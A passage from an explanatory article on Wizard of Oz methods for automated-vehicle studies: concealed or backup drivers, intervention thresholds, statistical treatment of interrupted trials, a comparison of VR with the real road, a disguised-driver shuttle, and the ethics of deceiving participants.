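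Consistency is harder when the hidden person also drives. Herbst, Domes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Standardizing Wizard of Oz Driving Behavior* that these drivers must reliably reproduce an automated driving style for the results to be valid. They recommend assisting the drivers because the task is difficult. Britten and colleagues did something similar by using cruise control to manage speed during normal driving while the experimenter in the back steered.

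The stops in front of the cardboard box still varied. The plan was to brake at about 0.3 g, enough to stop a car travelling at 45 mph in the distance available. In the runs where participants did not intervene, peak braking averaged 0.44 g. A human driver can brake at the right average rate and still press much harder for a moment, which passengers may notice.

Britten and colleagues used a single hidden driver to keep the experience consistent, but with only one driver, nobody can tell whether the results depend on that person's habits. Researchers can check this by using several drivers in random order, as long as each drives in every condition. If one driver does all the early-braking runs and another does all the late-braking ones, the researchers cannot separate the effect of braking timing from that of the driver. Even with a good design, three drivers are too few to show much about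 how much drivers differ in general, and all three need training.

### Fixing when the driver steps in

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments in which a hidden person controlled all or part of a robot. About 91% of the experiments restricted what the operator could make the robot do, but only 11% restricted how the operator could interpret what participants did. If the same pattern holds in on-road tests, researchers are more likely to set rules for a backup driver's posture, which restrict the driver's actions, than a threshold for intervening, which restricts how the driver interprets events.

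The Alcalá team told its driver in advance to act only on "critical and imminent damage", but two drivers could still disagree about when damage is imminent. A measured threshold, such as the braking needed to stop in time, would leave less to the driver's judgement. The driver must still be free to act earlier on a hazard the rule does not cover, and the researchers should record each time the driver does so.

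Researchers should write down what counts as an intervention before they collect any data. Otherwise, a team that has seen the results might treat a light touch on the brake as an intervention in one condition and ignore it in another.

A driver who knows which condition is being tested may expect trouble in the harsher one and take over sooner. Keeping the driver unaware of the condition, which researchers call blinding, removes this bias. Blinding is fairly safe if the conditions differ only in a light on the front bumper, which the driver does not need to see. At Alcalá it would have required another change, because the runs with the light also used a screen inside the car that announced "pedestrian detected" aloud.

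Blinding the driver to the type of braking is more dangerous. A driver who knows that the car should brake at 40 metres can recognise a failure there, but one who thinks the run might be a late-braking one has to wait until 20 metres. That cuts the time to react from about 4.2 seconds to 1.8. Most studies with people on the crosswalk should therefore tell the driver when the car will brake and accept some bias.

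### Moving the driver out of the car, or the car off the road

A remote operator leaves the driver's seat empty but can still influence participants through the vehicle's behaviour. For *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), two hidden researchers ran a street robot that appeared to need help from passers-by. One steered it and made it nod or wave, while the other used a video call to listen to what people said. The person steering had a set of prepared movements but could adapt them to each encounter, which made the robot more responsive but also meant that its behaviour varied slightly from person to person.

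With a full-sized car, a remote operator also has to cope with the connection delay, and some participants may guess that somebody is watching. Researchers need to ask participants whether they suspected this, as they would with a disguised driver.

On a closed track, researchers can keep the public out and, in some places, legally leave the driver's seat empty, but participants notice the protection. Berge and colleagues fenced off the cycle path and posted guards at the entrances, and one cyclist said they felt safer partly because "I know I'm participating in the experiment." Track results are therefore more useful for comparing conditions, such as a driver being present or absent, than for estimating how boldly people would cross a busy street.

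### Trials that the driver interrupts

Even with these measures, the driver may still intervene. Suppose a study randomly assigns 200 pedestrians to meet either a car that brakes hard or one that brakes gently, with 100 in each condition. Sixty cross in front of the hard-braking car and 68 in front of the gentle-braking one, a difference of 8 percentage points. The backup driver intervenes in 10 of the hard-braking trials and 2 of the gentle-braking ones, and none of those 12 pedestrians crosses.

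The researchers may want to exclude the interrupted trials because the car did not finish its planned approach. Without those trials, 60 of 90 pedestrians (66.7%) crossed in one condition and 68 of 98 (69.4%) crossed in the other. The exclusion alone shrinks the difference to 2.7 percentage points.

The difference between the two groups shrinks when trials with interventions are dropped because the driver intervened more often in one condition, and only with pedestrians who were still waiting. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and dropping those trials undoes that comparability by removing ten people who did not cross from one group and only two from the other. It also assumes that about two-thirds of the ten would have crossed if the driver had not intervened, the same share as in the rest of their group. People who were still hesitating when the driver braked may have been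 much less likely to cross.

Alternatively, researchers can keep every trial and count how many people crossed before any intervention. This gives the original 60% and 68%, which they should report next to the intervention rates of 10% and 2%. These figures describe how people responded to the car and its driver together, but not what the 12 pedestrians would have done if the driver had waited.

The researchers can also report bounds, the lowest and highest results that the missing outcomes allow. If none of the ten interrupted pedestrians would have crossed in front of the hard-braking car, the true figure is 60%, and if all of them would have, it is 70%. For the gentle car, the range is 68% to 70%. The advantage of gentle braking is therefore between −2 and 10 percentage points. Researchers don't have to guess the missing outcomes to calculate these bounds, but the bounds become too wide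 to be useful if the backup driver intervenes often.

A third method treats the interrupted trials as cut short, which statisticians call censoring. A trial that the driver stops after three seconds still shows that the pedestrian had not crossed by then. Suppose that 40 people in each condition cross within three seconds, and that all the interventions happen at that moment. In the hard-braking condition, 60 people are still waiting. The driver interrupts 10 of them, and 20 of the other 50 cross later. The estimated share who never cross is:

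60/100 × 30/50 = 36%

So 64% would have crossed. In the gentle condition, the driver interrupts 2 of the 60 people still waiting, and 28 of the other 58 cross later. The same calculation gives 69%, which is 5 points higher.

| Treatment of interrupted trials | Crossed, hard braking | Crossed, gentle braking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 66.7% | 69.4% | 2.7 points |
| Count crossings before any intervention | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
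| Report bounds | 60% to 70% | 68% to 70% | −2 to 10 points |
| Treat them as cut short | 64% | 69% | 5 points |

Censoring uses more of the data than dropping trials, but it assumes that pedestrians whose trials the driver interrupted would have behaved like the others who were still waiting. This is doubtful if the driver braked because someone looked ready to step out, but more plausible if the driver followed a threshold based only on the car's speed and distance. Computer replays of the car cannot test this assumption.

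Researchers should normally report the 8-point difference together with the intervention counts and the bounds. They should choose their main analysis before the experiment so that they can't pick the figure they prefer afterward. They also need to allow for chance. With 100 people in each condition, the 8-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, so this study would be too small to show whether the conditions differ, even without any interventions.

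Repeating an interrupted trial with the same pedestrian is a poor solution, because that person has seen the driver step in and may trust the car more or less afterwards. If people take part in several trials, the researchers should check whether the findings change when they leave out all data recorded from each person after the driver first stepped in.

Technical faults can create a similar problem. Berge and colleagues left out the eye-tracking data from one trial in which an experimenter's mistake kept the car from moving. A single fault like this hardly matters, but faults that happen mostly in one condition can bias the comparison as much as the backup driver's interventions do.

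### The same crosswalk in virtual reality

Virtual reality removes the need for a backup driver, because a simulated car cannot hurt anyone. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* used a digital copy of the Alcalá crosswalk to test whether people behave the same way in virtual reality. The 18 participants wore a headset and motion sensors and walked across a real space of 8 by 3 metres. The virtual car used the same two braking patterns and the same light as the real one.

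| Run | Distance from the car when people decided to cross | How safe people said they felt | Average strides in four seconds around the decision, real and virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking, no light | Greater in reality | Safer in reality | 2.54 and 2.22 |
| Late braking, no light | Greater in reality | No significant difference | 2.28 and 2.28 |
| Early braking, with light | No significant difference | No significant difference | 3.29 and 2.53 |
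| Late braking, with light | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.94 and 2.72 |

Without the light, people in virtual reality let the car come closer before they decided to cross. They also looked at the car for longer in all four runs, mainly after deciding. They were more cautious even though the car could not hurt them. The researchers suggest that curiosity about the virtual car slowed them down.

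When the car braked late, the light led people to decide earlier in virtual reality but not on the real road. A team that had tested only the virtual crosswalk would have concluded that the light works even with late braking. The virtual light may have been easier to see, and the researchers suggest matching its brightness to that of the real one.

Other problems may have contributed. The simulation ran at only 15 to 20 frames a second, some participants did not hear the engine, and half had never worn a headset. A finding of "no significant difference" could also mean that 18 participants were too few to detect one.

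This comparison cannot show how much the real backup driver affected people, because the headset, the sound and the physical danger all changed at once. Researchers could better study the driver's effect by showing participants the same virtual car with and without somebody at the wheel. They could include speeds that would be too dangerous on a road, then repeat one of the safer conditions with a real car to see whether the difference holds.

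### A shuttle that hides its driver

Dargahi Nobari and colleagues at TU Dortmund University built a Wizard of Oz shuttle for studies with passengers. It has nine passenger seats, and a wall separates them from the driver, who drives the whole route by hand. Three monitors on the wall show the road ahead live, since the wall blocks the passengers' view through the windscreen. The driver watches the passengers through a camera and uses other cameras in place of side mirrors.

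Passengers learn when they board the shuttle that a human driver is present, but they cannot see or talk to the driver during the ride. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues write that passengers soon come to think the vehicle ends at the wall, but give no figures. Passengers who forget about the driver may still feel safer from being told about the driver when they boarded.

The shuttle also cannot imitate how software drives, because a person may brake, accelerate, choose gaps in traffic or handle an ambiguous situation differently. The researchers therefore rule out using it to assess the safety of an automated driving system. Passengers' opinions of the ride would also partly reflect how the person drove. The shuttle is better suited to testing functions that really are automatic, such as software that monitors passengers or displays that give them information.

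The team has also built a full-size copy of the passenger compartment in a laboratory, with a screen that shows recorded journeys and loudspeakers that play traffic noise. Passengers can safely experience a simulated malfunction there, but they do not feel braking or cornering because the compartment does not move.

In one study, 16 people reacted to critical events alone or with actors playing other passengers. The rides alone used rural scenes and the shared rides used urban ones, so the scenery could explain some of the difference between the two conditions. The researchers acknowledge this. They also did not directly measure whether participants felt that the shuttle was automated. They plan to run matching studies in the laboratory and in the moving shuttle, which would show how much the results depend on the setting.

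### Deceiving participants and emptying the seat

Most of these methods involve withholding information from participants. The Dortmund team tells passengers about the driver for ethical reasons. Berge and colleagues falsely told cyclists that the car could drive itself, and explained at the end how it worked. Britten and colleagues disclosed only part of the arrangement. They told participants that an experimenter in the back had controls for use in an emergency or to "augment the automation", but this person was steering whenever the car appeared to drive itself.

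Deception is easier to justify when the physical risk is low, researchers could not answer the question without deceiving people, and participants learn the truth afterwards. An ethics committee can check the first two conditions in advance. The third is hard to meet with passers-by, who never agreed to take part and may leave before anyone can speak to them.

A good debriefing also protects participants after the experiment. Most of the Alcalá participants became more confident about meeting automated cars, but the car had been programmed to stop regardless of what they did. Researchers should explain this before participants leave, so that nobody steps in front of another company's car expecting it to stop.

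Removing the driver avoids some of the deception but adds physical risk, including to people outside the study, which is hard to justify on a public road for research on behaviour alone. By disguising the driver convincingly, researchers can answer much the same question while keeping someone ready to brake. In cities where driverless services already operate, they can also observe how people behave around cars that are allowed to run without a driver. They cannot control how these cars drive, but their study adds no new danger.

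### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the driver's influence only if researchers describe it. In Riek's review of robot experiments from 2001 to 2011, only 3.7% of experiments reported measuring the hidden operator's errors, and 5.4% reported training the operator. Those figures are old and do not cover cars, but some recent vehicle studies have gaps too. Berge and colleagues do not know how many cyclists believed the car was automated, and Britten and colleagues did not ask. Izquierdo and colleagues do better by giving the wording of their briefing and stating that the driver never intervened, although their threshold for intervention is open to interpretation.

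A paper on a test with a backup driver should report:

- who sat where in the vehicle, and what participants could see of them
- what the researchers told participants about the driver, and what participants believed afterwards
- the intervention threshold, when the researchers set it, and whether the driver knew which condition was running
- how many interventions happened in each condition and at what point in the trial, even if there were none
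- how the researchers analysed interrupted trials, and whether another method would change the result.
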